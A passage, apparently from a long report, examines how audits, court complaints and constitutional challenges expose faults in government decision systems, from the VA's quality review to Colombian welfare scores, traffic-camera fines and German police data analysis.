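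The Court next counted the AI systems that the government was using or had tested. It found 433 across 70 departments and agencies, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register that the government had set up after the childcare scandal. A spokesman for the Court said there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because systems in a lower risk class escape strict European rules. The gap in the register hurts complainants as much as auditors, because someone who doesn't know that software was involved in a decision will probably not ask a judge to look at it.

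Audit offices sometimes look more closely at how a system affects people. In December 2021, Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned that the city's risk score for welfare fraud might be using gender and residential area. According to an article in the Dutch IT journal Compact, a member of parliament then asked about local governments' algorithms, and the interior minister declined to commission a national investigation, partly because such investigations were the municipalities' responsibility. Public overseers also examined Michigan's unemployment fraud software and Australia's automated welfare debts, although people in both places were also complaining about those systems.

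In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has followed the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) as it automates disability claims. Legis1 (2026) reports that a GAO scientist summarised eleven years of that work for a House subcommittee in July 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO had made 43 recommendations since 2021, and the VA had implemented 28 of them. That is a respectable record for non-binding advice, but it doesn't show whether the outcomes of veterans' claims improved. A study of an older VA review programme tried to measure that.

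### An experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A veteran with a disability from military service can claim compensation from the Veterans Benefits Administration. If it refuses or pays too little, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Board's roughly 90 judges sign decisions that staff attorneys usually draft. A veteran who loses again can go to an independent court, the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which may remand the case (send it back to the Board for a new decision). People made all the decisions in the study, without an algorithm.

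Disputed claims took an average of seven years to resolve, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account by the Stanford institute where the study's lead author works. In one quarter of 2016, 7% of the cases that the benefits administration counted as resolved were those of veterans who had died waiting.

The Board started its quality review programme in 1998, officially to measure accuracy and reduce remands. It chose draft decisions at random rather than picking those that looked doubtful. A team of full-time attorneys read each selected draft before it went out. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct it.

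The Board had not designed this as an experiment, but it selected drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike in everything except the review. If the review prevented errors, reviewed decisions should have been appealed or remanded less often. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested this with the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, of which reviewers had seen 5–10%. They found "no appreciable effects on appeals or remands".

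The null result is unlikely to be due to a small sample. Five per cent of 600,000 decisions is 30,000 reviewed decisions. If veterans appeal about 8% of decisions, chance alone would move the reviewed group's appeal rate by roughly 0.3 percentage points either way, so a fall from 8% to 7% would have stood out.

Another possibility is that the programme could never have prevented many appeals. If reviewers flag 6% of drafts, and veterans would have appealed 8% of all drafts, flagged or not, then even perfect corrections by judges would prevent only about five of the 80 appeals expected from every 1,000 reviewed decisions. The review could prevent many more only if flagged drafts were much likelier than others to end in an appeal. Two of the researchers, Ho and the law professor David Marcus, wrote in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that decisions the reviewers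 had declared free of error were about as likely to be appealed as those they had never seen, so the reviewers' approval was almost no help in predicting whether a veteran would appeal.

Appeals are an imperfect measure of quality even in a randomised study. A reviewer who persuades a judge to withdraw a benefit granted by mistake makes the decision more accurate but may cause an appeal. Such appeals could offset some of those that other improvements prevent, although it would take many of them to hide the effect of a programme that was otherwise working.

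### How 94% and three quarters can both be true

For more than a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that its reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them. The Board's figure comes from a random sample of all decisions, while the court's covers only those that veterans chose to appeal, so we can't infer from it that the Board's real accuracy was about 25%.

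If reviewers pass 1,000 decisions, veterans appeal 80 of them, and the court sends back three quarters of those, then 60 decisions have turned out faulty. The court never sees the 920 that veterans didn't appeal, and the total number of faulty decisions depends on how many of those it would have sent back.

| Unappealed decisions the court would also have sent back | Faulty decisions per 1,000 | Accuracy by the court's standard |
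|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 94% |
| 10% | 152 | 85% |
| 50% | 520 | 48% |
| 75% | 750 | 25% |

The appeals cannot show which row is right. The Board drew the most favourable conclusion from them in its reply to GAO, noting that veterans leave over 92% of its decisions unappealed. Curda (2023), a GAO director, printed the reply with her testimony to Congress, *VA Disability Benefits*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2024) confirmed the figure, with an appeal rate of 7.4% for the previous year. But the figure does not measure satisfaction, because many of those veterans had nothing to appeal. Under its newer procedure, the Board allowed 27% of appeals in 2025, refused 20%, and returned another 29% to the benefits administration for more work, which a veteran cannot challenge in court (Hennings, 2026, *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*). If every court appeal came from the refused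 fifth, an overall rate of 8% would mean that two in five refused veterans went to court. The real share is lower, because people also appeal partial wins.

Appealed cases are not typical of all decisions, because veterans and their lawyers have some idea of which decisions are weak and good reason not to appeal the sound ones. The true accuracy was probably much higher than 25%.

A remand is also a milder finding than it sounds. By Curda's analysis, about three quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had not explained its decisions adequately. In most remands, the veteran's lawyer and the VA's lawyer agreed to send the case back, and no judge ruled on it. The Board said the court reversed its decisions outright in only one or two dozen cases a year, out of 7,000–9,000 appeals. Hennings, a former Board judge who now represents veterans, cites research by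 Ridgway and Ames which found that the Board often reaches the same result after a remand, with better reasons. However, court officials told GAO that when the two sides agree on a remand, the VA is generally acknowledging an error or a need for more information.

The reviewers used a narrower test. They had to respect the judges' discretion, so they looked for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". Whether a thin explanation counts as an error is nearly always debatable. But the Board can't just say that its reviewers were measuring something else, because one of the programme's stated aims was to reduce remands. GAO reported in 2005 that the Board had stopped counting errors that could not lead to a reversal or a remand. The Board's accuracy figure was meant to give some indication of how its decisions would fare in court.

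Ho and Marcus found that, in the same decisions, the reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. Because both assessed the same decisions, differences between appealed and unappealed cases cannot explain the gap. It could be explained by the different tests that the reviewers and the court applied, or by the fact that a veteran's lawyer had pointed out the weaknesses to the court.

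It also supplies part of what the detection model lacked, a figure for how often examiners recognise a fault in a decision they review. A review that covers 5% of decisions but recognises bad reasoning one-sixth as often as the court finds about as many cases of it as the court would by examining 0.8% of decisions at random. Veterans appealed around 8% of decisions to the court. If the court's view is taken as correct, appeals exposed roughly ten times as many instances of this one kind of fault as the Board's own review. The veterans had access to specialised lawyers and a court that hears only veterans' cases, so the ratio will not hold for a homeless man with a wrong welfare score.

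### A reviewer with a stake in the result

The Board's reviewers had two conflicting jobs, because every error they sent to a judge for correction also lowered the Board's accuracy rate. The Board used that rate to show Congress its performance, and the rate also affected its funding. Stricter review would have helped veterans but made the Board look worse. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records in the 2019 study that the programme's lack of effect was "likely by design".

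*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues more bluntly that the Board used the programme to "mollify" Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy. Its first author, David Ames, had run the review office and later joined a law firm that represents veterans. He therefore knows the programme unusually well, but may also have a motive to distance himself from it. The claim about the Board's intent depends at least partly on his opinion of his old employer, though the randomised comparison does not.

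The VA's own general counsel also questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because so many cases were coming back from the court. In 2017 about 100 of the Board's attorneys sent congressional committees a statement of lost confidence, complaining of production quotas and poor training. The Board then raised its output by 62%, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and reported 94% accuracy. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Quality may have held up despite the rush, but a simpler explanation is that the measure could not detect a decline.

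Mashaw's case for preferring quality control to hearings assumed that the agency would want to know its error rate. The Board had the random samples and skilled staff that such a system needs, but it wanted a high accuracy figure.

### What GAO found, and what the Board changed

GAO reviewed the programme between July 2022 and November 2023. Its auditors analysed the Board's data, interviewed officials and outside experts, and held group discussions with randomly chosen judges and attorneys. Curda told Congress that a single official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. It rebuilt the data from old memos and emails, but the resulting accuracy rates did not match the ones it had reported. It also gave GAO two versions of another error file, which listed 208 and 199 errors for the same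 year, and could not explain the difference.

Judges were free to ignore the reviewers' memoranda, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors before issuing decisions. The Board read the court's remands and sorted them by reason, but had not studied what caused them. This is a serious gap, because thousands of veterans a year were in effect telling the Board where its decisions were weak. Each successful appeal got one veteran a new decision, but as far as GAO could tell, the Board had never systematically tried to fix the cause of the pattern across them.

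In 2022, the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they read under the newer procedure. Because the sample was random, GAO could estimate that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions may have contained an error. Appeals can't support such an estimate, however many are filed. But the estimate covers only what the Board itself calls an error, and random sampling can't correct for a definition that leaves out most of the problem.

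GAO made four recommendations, and the agency has acted on two. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), which GAO keeps up to date, the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024, and a second official now certifies the calculation. Judges must also say whether they will correct each error. They rejected only 0.35% of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, according to an earlier status page, GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. This may show that the review now works well, but the rate would also be low if reviewers raised only points that no judge could dispute.

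The Board also renamed its "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate", a more modest term. According to Hennings, the Board's reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions in 2024, so at least 95% of those decisions passed. Hennings also reports that the court returns about 80% of appealed decisions, in line with the long-standing pattern.

GAO still listed the other two recommendations as open in March 2025. The first is that the Board investigate the causes of common errors and remands, and the Board has hired a consultant for this. The second is that it study whether its judges decide similar cases alike. The Board refuses, arguing that pressure for consistency would threaten judges' independence. GAO replied that it wanted a study, not a quota. It pointed to the Social Security Administration, which drew "heat maps" of its judges' decisions and could see whether all of them made a particular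 error or only one did. That kind of analysis would be more useful for detecting a faulty program than another accuracy percentage.

A bill before Congress would write a quality assurance programme for the Board into law, but it has not advanced since a subcommittee hearing in June 2025, according to WTFVote's *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025* (2025). In May 2026, a House committee approved a narrower bill that would require the Board's annual report to identify the causes of delays and remands, according to Congress Docket's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025).

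### From human judges to software

The experiment tested only how an agency's own attorneys reviewed decisions made by people, so its results are limited evidence about audits of government algorithms.

The Board's errors came from about 90 judges, and 90–95% of its decisions never went through quality review. Quality review of software could achieve much more, because one fault can affect many cases. But reviewers would need to question the rule itself, whereas an "undebatable" error is usually a departure from the rule.

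The study also had no group of drafts that went to outside reviewers, so it cannot show that independence would have helped, though there are reasons to think it would. *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the VA's inspector general, who is independent of the offices that decide claims, found at least one error in each of 17,900 disability decisions made between June 2024 and May 2025. This was not an audit of an algorithm either, but it measured the extent of a problem and made it public. The errors led to overpayments, which veterans are unlikely to complain about.

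The conflict of interest applies to software more directly than the null result does. An agency that has bought a tool to clear a backlog has the same reasons to report good figures as a Board with a production quota. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that VA employees said in November 2026 that an automated tool for speeding up claims was making mistakes that could delay or deny benefits. A veteran who loses money that way can appeal to the Board, but its judges decide the claim afresh and can grant it without asking what the tool did wrong.

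## Complaints about welfare scoring and eligibility systems

A tutela judge can settle a dispute over a welfare score without asking how the software produced it. In Manuela and Francisco's case, a new survey settled the dispute, and the constitutional court never decided whether the old score had been wrong. Three other tutelas ended differently, but the judges did not test the scoring formula in those cases either. Courts in Arkansas, South Africa and Poland struck down the rules of a welfare system, but none of the challengers was an individual acting alone.

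### How Sisbén turns a survey into a decision

Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, describes Sisbén as a database combined with an algorithm, meaning a series of rules that run automatically. Municipalities survey households, the national planning department sets the method and produces the results, and each social programme chooses which results it will accept.

Juzgado Octavo de Pequeñas Causas Laborales de Bogotá's *Acción de Tutela No. 11001-41-05-008-2021-00666-00* (2021), a ruling by a minor labour court, records how the planning offices explained the method to the judge. The software combines answers about the home, the household and each person in it, and ranks the household by its capacity to generate income. There are 51 levels: A1 to A5, B1 to B7, C1 to C18 and D1 to D21. Everyone in a household that shares its spending gets the same level. The survey covers permanent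 physical limitations, such as difficulty moving, but not illness.

People who disagree with their level can ask for a new survey, and for another one six months after the latest result comes out. The national planning department told the judge that a new survey was the only way to change the level, and that it would probably do so only if the household's circumstances had changed. A new survey can correct a data fault, which is a wrong or outdated fact about the household, but not a formula fault, where the calculation produces the wrong result from correct facts.

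### A woman of 83 at level D1

In 2021, a man filed a tutela, Colombia's individual constitutional complaint, for his 83-year-old aunt, who had high blood pressure and lung disease and spent her days in bed. He was 67 and paraplegic, and she lived with him in his wife's house. The old version of Sisbén, Colombia's welfare scoring system, had put her at level 0, but after a survey in July 2019 she was placed in D1, which means neither poor nor vulnerable. He said that her situation hadn't changed for years and asked the judge to have the score corrected.

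The judge declared the tutela inadmissible. The woman could have requested a new survey, and although her nephew said he had gone to the office several times, he had no proof. More than two years had passed since the survey, and the judge saw no evidence that she had lost any medical care or benefits because of D1. The judge did not examine the data or the formula.

The city and national planning offices replied on the same day and contradicted each other. The city's office had checked the national department's website and found no survey of the complainant under the current version of Sisbén, while the national department found a valid one with the result D1. The judge noted both replies and relied on the D1 record without asking why the replies differed.

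The nephew's account also gave reason to suspect the formula. If her classification had changed while her circumstances had not, the method may have caused the change. Sisbén had just moved from its third version to its fourth. The new result might still have been defensible, for example if the software counted her relatives' house and income as partly hers. Nobody in the case investigated either possibility. The city ordered a new survey on its own initiative, but a survey could not test the formula.

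### A family surveyed four months too late

A judge in Bello, near Medellín, did check the data. A survey on 9 July 2021 had placed an unemployed mother and her daughter at A4, in extreme poverty. But Familias en Acción, a cash programme for poor families with children, was enrolling only families on a list based on Sisbén data from 8 March. The next list would use data from June 2022, so she was told to wait a year.

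*Sentencia # 180 de 2021* (Juzgado Segundo Laboral del Circuito de Bello, 2021) upheld the cut-off date without discussing whether to make an exception for this household. It also denied the mother's request for a youth programme because her daughter was still in the ninth grade.

The agency's reply revealed a different fault. The ruling mentions only those two programmes when describing the mother's request, but the agency added that she did not qualify for Ingreso Solidario, a pandemic cash programme, because her score was 42.17. That score came from the old version of Sisbén. The programme's manual called for each person's most recent survey, so the judge concluded that the agency had used the wrong record. She ordered the agency to update the database and put the household on the list of potential beneficiaries within ten working days.

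The case took 11 days from admission to ruling, which is very fast for finding a mistake the agency had apparently not noticed. Other households may well have had the same problem, since the programme's database could have kept an old score for anyone who was surveyed again later. Comparing the two databases would have shown how many households were affected, but the judge ordered an update for only one.

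In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-159 de 2023* (2023), a group of women left out of Ingreso Solidario complained that some of them had never had a Sisbén interview, and so had no survey to correct, while others had scores that did not reflect their situation. The court lists a non-binding appeal to the president's office among the ruling's subjects.

### A birth date that was two days wrong

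The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-413 de 2024* (2024) concerned a much smaller error with worse consequences. A mother of three, whom the court calls Inés, had received Familias en Acción payments for years until they stopped in January 2023. The agency's database listed her birth date as 26 November instead of 28 November, so it did not match the civil registry. According to Inés, an employee told her that the system seemed to have swapped her birth date with her son's.

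She sent the agency a copy of her identity document in May 2023. It replied in June that it could not change the information. She wrote again in July, got no answer, and filed a tutela on 1 November. Nine days later the agency sent a letter about school enrolment and her Sisbén status that did not mention the birth date. Two courts accepted the letter as an answer and closed the case as moot.

The Corte Constitucional overturned both decisions in October 2024. The case was not moot, because the agency had not dealt with her correction request. The court found violations of four rights, including habeas data, which in Colombia includes the right to have personal data corrected. It held that agencies running social programmes have a heightened duty to handle correction requests promptly, because a wrong record can cost someone the money they live on.

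The agency had to process her correction within ten working days. It also had fifteen days to work out whether she would have kept her payments if her birth date had been recorded correctly, pay her any arrears, and check which current programmes she qualified for. By then Familias en Acción had closed, and she had gone 21 months without a payment.

The court closely examined the data and how the agency handled it, but did not ask whether the software had processed her case correctly in other respects. The wrong birth date was one reason for the suspension, but may not have been the main one. Her Sisbén record was "in verification", which also suspended payments. By May 2024 the stated reason was that the education levels recorded for her household had got worse. Her Sisbén level had meanwhile moved from A4 to B7, and she did not know why. Familias en Acción generally accepted households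 only up to B4.

Both results may have been correct, but a check that treats falling education levels as suspicious could also flag families for innocent reasons, such as an interviewer recording a school year differently. The agency said Inés had to resolve the problem herself by updating her information or asking for a new survey. If the check was badly designed, each affected family would have to do the same, and none would have reason to think that others had the same problem.

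### Three cases that reached the rule itself

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state then switched to software with fixed rules, which used about 60 symptoms and conditions to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

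Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas heard similar stories from many clients and sued for several of them. The litigation revealed that the software vendor had installed a version of the rules that did not account for diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error alone gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. The complaints had exposed real faults in the formula, but the state court struck down the method in 2018 because the state had not given proper notice of it. Arkansas introduced a different assessment in 2019. People who lost care under that one also sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court let their claims about inadequate notice go ahead.

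South Africa's case is larger and still undecided. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in 2020 as emergency pandemic aid and now pays 370 rand a month to about 8 million people. People had to apply online, and software compared their details with government databases and checked their bank accounts every month. These checks are automated rules and data matches, which don't require machine learning. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, a research institute that brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, the bank check counted any money in the account as financial means, including loans, occasional help from relatives and money held for somebody else.

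In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared six of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, according to *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken. They covered the online-only application, the income threshold, the value of the grant, the definition of income, the database checks, and a ban on new evidence in appeals. The ban makes faults especially hard to detect because it prevents applicants from showing that a database is wrong. According to Roberts (2026), the court found that the system's design unlawfully excluded millions of otherwise eligible applicants.

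The ruling also contains figures for the whole system, which a tutela almost never does. allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* reports that after new rules in 2022, approvals fell from about 11 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8 million, so the share approved stayed at about 70%. Most of the initial drop therefore seems to have come from people not applying under the new rules, rather than from the automated checks. By March 2023 the approved share was down to about 57%, which could reflect the checks, the threshold or a different mix of applicants. An auditor who sampled only decided applications would have missed everyone who could not get online to apply.

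The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. Daily Maverick (2026) notes that the state can keep expanding its digital processes in the meantime. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled three months later, and that the finance ministry had insisted on delaying a permanent replacement for the grant until it did.

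In Poland, job centres used a questionnaire and a points system from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Officials could change the result but rarely did. In June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in a case brought by the Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, rather than by an unemployed person. The Commissioner had asked the Tribunal to review the law itself. The Tribunal objected that a minister's regulation, rather than an act of parliament, determined which personal data the system used. It did not decide whether the points put people in the right profile. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019.

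### Whether complaints find bad data more easily than bad formulas

| Case | Who brought it | Household data | Formula or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuela and Francisco | The pair themselves | New survey, no ruling on the old score | Formula not tested |
| Woman of 83, Bogotá | Her nephew | Not examined | Not examined |
| Family in Bello | The mother | Update ordered | Cut-off date upheld, formula not examined |
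| Inés | Inés | Correction process ordered | Formula not examined |
| Arkansas | Recipients with legal aid lawyers | Not the main issue | Coding faults exposed, method struck down over notice |
| South Africa | Two organisations | Database checks found unlawful | Several rules found unlawful, appeal pending |
| Poland | The ombudsman | Not examined | Struck down over its legal basis |

Judges acted on faulty data in two of the four Sisbén tutelas and on a faulty formula in none. This fits the claim that complaints expose bad data more readily than bad formulas, but four rulings are very little evidence. Nobody showed that the Sisbén formula was faulty, either, and if it was sound, complaints could not have exposed a fault in it.

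I find the practical reasons more convincing than the count.

Inés could prove her birthday with an identity card, but she had no way of knowing how much weight the software gave to a year of schooling. Colombian law lets people correct facts about themselves, and Sisbén's rules offer a new survey, but neither lets anyone correct a weight in the formula. A judge with ten days to rule can compare two documents, but testing a statistical model takes longer and usually needs an expert.

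The distinction between data and formula is also less clear than the claim implies. When the South African bank check counts a loan as income, the applicant sees a mistake about her own finances. But the bank's figure is correct, and the fault is in the definition of income, which affects everyone who borrows. A judge who only told the agency to ignore that loan would be treating a faulty rule as an error in one person's record. Some of the apparent data faults in tutelas, including the old score in Bello, may also be faults in the rules.

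The challengers in Arkansas and South Africa could compare many people's experiences. Legal Aid's lawyers had many clients whose hours had fallen without any improvement in their health, while the nephew in Bogotá had only his aunt's case. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, found a similar division in 43 disputes over AI systems. Individuals usually acted when a system had caused them tangible harm, and public interest groups also took up harms that were diffuse or hard to trace to one person. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact disputes, so the study can't show how often either kind of challenge succeeds.

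Pi and colleagues also advise challengers to rely on procedural rights, not only on technical arguments. This is sensible advice for winning a case, as Arkansas and Poland show, but it is less helpful for finding faults in a calculation.

### Access to the code

Complainants would be more likely to find a fault in a formula if they could see how the software works. In August 2020 a Colombian citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui, asked the government for the source code of CoronApp, its pandemic phone app. He wanted the public to be able to check how the app handled personal data. He was not disputing a decision about himself, and the app did not score households. The agencies refused, citing security, copyright and users' privacy.

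He filed a tutela in December 2020 and lost twice within three months. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025) overturned those decisions on 26 February 2025, four years after the second defeat. The court held that the agencies had not proved that publication would cause the harm they feared, and it criticised the lower judges for refusing access on the ground that the subject was technical. *Algorithmic transparency*, a note by the law firm OlarteMoure, reports that the court ordered disclosure of the code. The health institute that owned the app had said in 2021 that the app had already served its purpose, so the ruling came too late for anyone to correct a fault while people depended on it.

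The ruling may be more useful for other systems. It led the inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the national ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) to issue official standards, *Estandares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025). The inspector general's office had earlier argued to the court that the refusal was lawful and that debates in Congress and an external audit already provided oversight of the app.

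According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, the two offices' joint directive requires agencies to publish information about their algorithms. An agency asked for source code must supply the code or an explanation of it. An explanation might have helped the nephew in Bogotá understand why his aunt's classification changed. It would probably not have exposed the fault in Arkansas, where the installed software failed to account for diabetes as the rules intended.

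## Automated fines and police data systems

The people in the welfare cases knew that an agency had refused them something, even if they couldn't tell why. People who are fined also find out, because the authority eventually has to contact them to collect the money. But when police software searches stored records, the people in those records may never learn of the search.

### From a camera image to a fine

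Colombia's traffic cameras are simple technology. They record a vehicle with the date, time and place, and the authority looks up the number plate in a national register. The image first leads to a *comparendo*, which is a summons, not a fine. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-051/16* (2016) describes the procedure. The authority must send the registered owner the summons and the evidence. The owner can pay, or object within eleven working days and have a public hearing. If the owner does neither, the authority holds the hearing anyway and can impose the fine. Administrative appeals are possible only at that hearing, so an owner who never received the summons can be fined and lose the right to appeal on the same day.

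Since 2017 the authority has had ten working days to validate the image and three more to notify the owner, according to a Medellín tutela file published by Rama Judicial. Once final, the fine goes into Simit, a national database, and blocks vehicle paperwork, including a change of owner.

The 2016 ruling concerned three women whose cars had been caught speeding. In June 2014, cameras in Arjona, a town in the north, recorded Marizuly Naranjo's car twice and Luz Alma Osorio's once. Naranjo said she first heard of her fines the following February, when two payment demands arrived. Osorio found out in April, when she tried to sell her car. María Eugenia Gaviria discovered a 2013 fine from Medellín by looking in Simit. Each fine was about 300,000 pesos. The state notified all three women only after the deadline for objecting had passed. Michigan's automated fraud penalties had the same problem.

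Gaviria, Naranjo and Osorio each filed a tutela over the missing notice and won, but the Corte Constitucional reversed all three decisions. Gaviria had waited 22 months to file without giving a reason, and Medellín had tried to deliver notice by post twice before putting up public notices. In the other two cases, the court agreed that Arjona had violated due process. The town could not prove that it had notified Naranjo at all, and although it had a signed receipt from Osorio, nothing showed that the envelope had contained the evidence. Both women still lost under the subsidiarity rule because they could sue in the administrative courts, though few people will bring a full lawsuit over 308,000 pesos.

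The file also contained a hint of a wider fault. Arjona told the judge that Naranjo had not requested a hearing, but the law requires one whether or not the driver asks. The town said it had held the hearings anyway, so it is unclear how many other drivers its confusion affected. The Corte Constitucional called the conduct negligent but ordered Arjona only to answer Naranjo's request for proof of notification.

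None of the three women is recorded as disputing her speed. Complaints about notice can show that an authority's letters fail to arrive, but not whether its cameras measure speed correctly.

Later complainants seem to have shared a template. At least three tutelas in the Rama Judicial archive describe the missing notice in nearly the same phrases and cite the 2016 ruling in support, even though the women in that case lost on that point. A template makes it easier to complain, which should help detection. But the number of complaints then depends partly on how widely the template circulates, and a judge who has read many copies may stop looking for what is unusual in the next one.

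### Who was driving

A number plate identifies the car but not the driver, so the person fined may have been at home when the camera recorded the car. Arjona told the judge in Osorio's case that its images left out the driver to protect privacy.

In July 2017 Congress made the problem worse with a law that held vehicle owners jointly liable with the driver for offences detected by camera. Héctor Guillermo Mantilla Rueda asked the constitutional court to strike down the law, which any Colombian citizen can do without having been harmed by it. This procedure is much slower than a tutela. The court admitted his challenge in October 2017, suspended the case for over a year, and decided it in February 2020.

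Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-038/20* (2020) struck the provision down. The state may punish people only for offences they committed themselves, and it must prove who committed them. A camera image is valid evidence that an offence took place, but owning the car doesn't prove that the owner was driving, and people can own a car without having a licence. Under the 2017 law, owners could attend the hearing, but evidence that somebody else was driving would have been irrelevant. Their only real defence was that the car was stolen or not theirs.

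Bogotá and Medellín replied that in practice they made owners pay only after establishing that the owner had committed the offence. The court answered that the provision did not require this. It did not check how the cities decided cases, and the ruling includes no estimate of how many owners had paid for offences committed by someone else.

The court also noticed a financial incentive to accept the offence. A person who does so within five days and takes a traffic course pays half the fine. An owner who wasn't driving may reasonably take the discount, and the authority then records a confession instead of a complaint that could reveal the error. Discounts of this kind probably lower the claim rate.

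The court expressly allowed the cameras to keep running, and they did. It said Congress could still hold owners responsible for matters within their control, such as brakes, insurance and inspections, where the number plate is much better evidence of who is responsible. In 2022 it treated a newer law on owners' duties as a separate question because that law did not expressly make owners share the driver's fine.

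People soon tried to use the 2020 ruling in their own cases. Rama Judicial's *Sentencia N° 089 de 2020* (2020) concerns an owner in Medellín who learned of a 2018 summons only after the authority had imposed the fine, and who then asked for the fine to be annulled under C-038. Another Medellín court read C-038 narrowly in an appeal ruling published by Rama Judicial, pointing out that only one paragraph of the law had been struck down and that the rest of the procedure was still valid. Bogotá's traffic authority told a driver in September 2023 that the ruling did not apply to his case, according to a tutela file from Rama Judicial. Mantilla's challenge removed a faulty rule for the whole country, but individual owners still had to argue about the rules that remained.

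### A tax penalty issued by a computer

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, uses a computer to issue penalties for late tax returns, under a fixed rule that is easy to check. In 2017 a tax tribunal still cancelled penalties against a company called Khan Properties, because the statute required an officer to determine the penalty and the tribunal took "officer" to mean a human being.

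This was an ordinary tax appeal, not a constitutional complaint, but it exposed a fault that a quality review would almost certainly have missed. A reviewer would have compared the deadline with the date of the return and marked the penalty correct. The calculation was right, but as the tribunal read the law, the computer had no power to impose the penalty.

The company's complaint exposed the fault, but Parliament responded by protecting the system. The Finance Act 2020 allowed the authority to use a computer for such tasks and treated this as if it had always been the law.

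### Complaining about a search one cannot prove

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the US company Palantir, which its police ran under the name hessenDATA. The program links previously separate police databases so officers can search them together. The data included case files, records from seized phones, and lists of phones that had been near a particular mast. Hesse passed a law to authorise this in 2018, and Hamburg copied most of that law in 2019.

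Someone whose details turn up in such a search usually has no way of finding out. Franziska Görlitz, of the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), says in heise online's *Police Data Analysis* that people, including whistleblowers and witnesses, get into police databases quite quickly. A witness to a burglary could therefore appear years later in an analysis of an unrelated matter. If the court had required complainants to prove such a search, hardly anyone could have complained.

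Germany's constitutional court has long dealt with this problem by letting people challenge a secret surveillance power directly, normally within a year of the law taking effect. Five people complained about Hesse's law in July 2019, including Silvia Gingold, who is named in their lawyer's letter to the court (Singelnstein, 2022). Six more complained about Hamburg's in November 2020. Hesse's government objected that the complaint failed on subsidiarity and that the complainants had not shown how the law affected them. The court accepted the central part of both complaints because a violation of the complainants' rights "appears possible" (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023, German text).

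That is a low bar. In Hamburg, it allowed the court to void the power before the police had ever used it, and no audit of a working system could have caught the problem sooner.

Although the complaint got past the first bar, the court refused to consider whether the laws had adequate safeguards for self-learning software, or adequate rules on transparency and legal protection. The complainants had not explained in enough detail why other police and data protection laws failed to supply those safeguards. The refusal may be procedurally fair, but it excluded the questions that an auditor of the software would probably have asked first.

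### What the German court found and required

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the official English version of the judgment, gives figures that Hesse's interior ministry supplied at the hearing. About 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, they used it to prevent possible future crimes, and the other 2,000 concerned dangers to specific legal interests. The complaint thus revealed roughly how often the police used the system, but not how many people's data they had searched.

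The court ruled against the power to search for the first of these purposes, which accounted for six in seven cases. It accepted that automated analysis can help prevent serious crime and that the state may use it in principle. But the more a program can reveal about someone, the stronger the reason the police must have for using it. If the program can build something close to a personality profile, or expose uninvolved people to investigation, there must be at least an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as someone's life or liberty, and neither law required this.

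A legislature that wants a lower threshold has to restrict the program instead. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the law itself must limit which data and methods of analysis the police may use. Authorities can fill in technical details, but they have to document and publish them.

Hesse could keep using its power until 30 September 2023 under stricter conditions. Officers needed concrete grounds to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and that similar ones would follow. They had to justify each use in writing and leave out data from the most intrusive surveillance, such as the bugging of homes.

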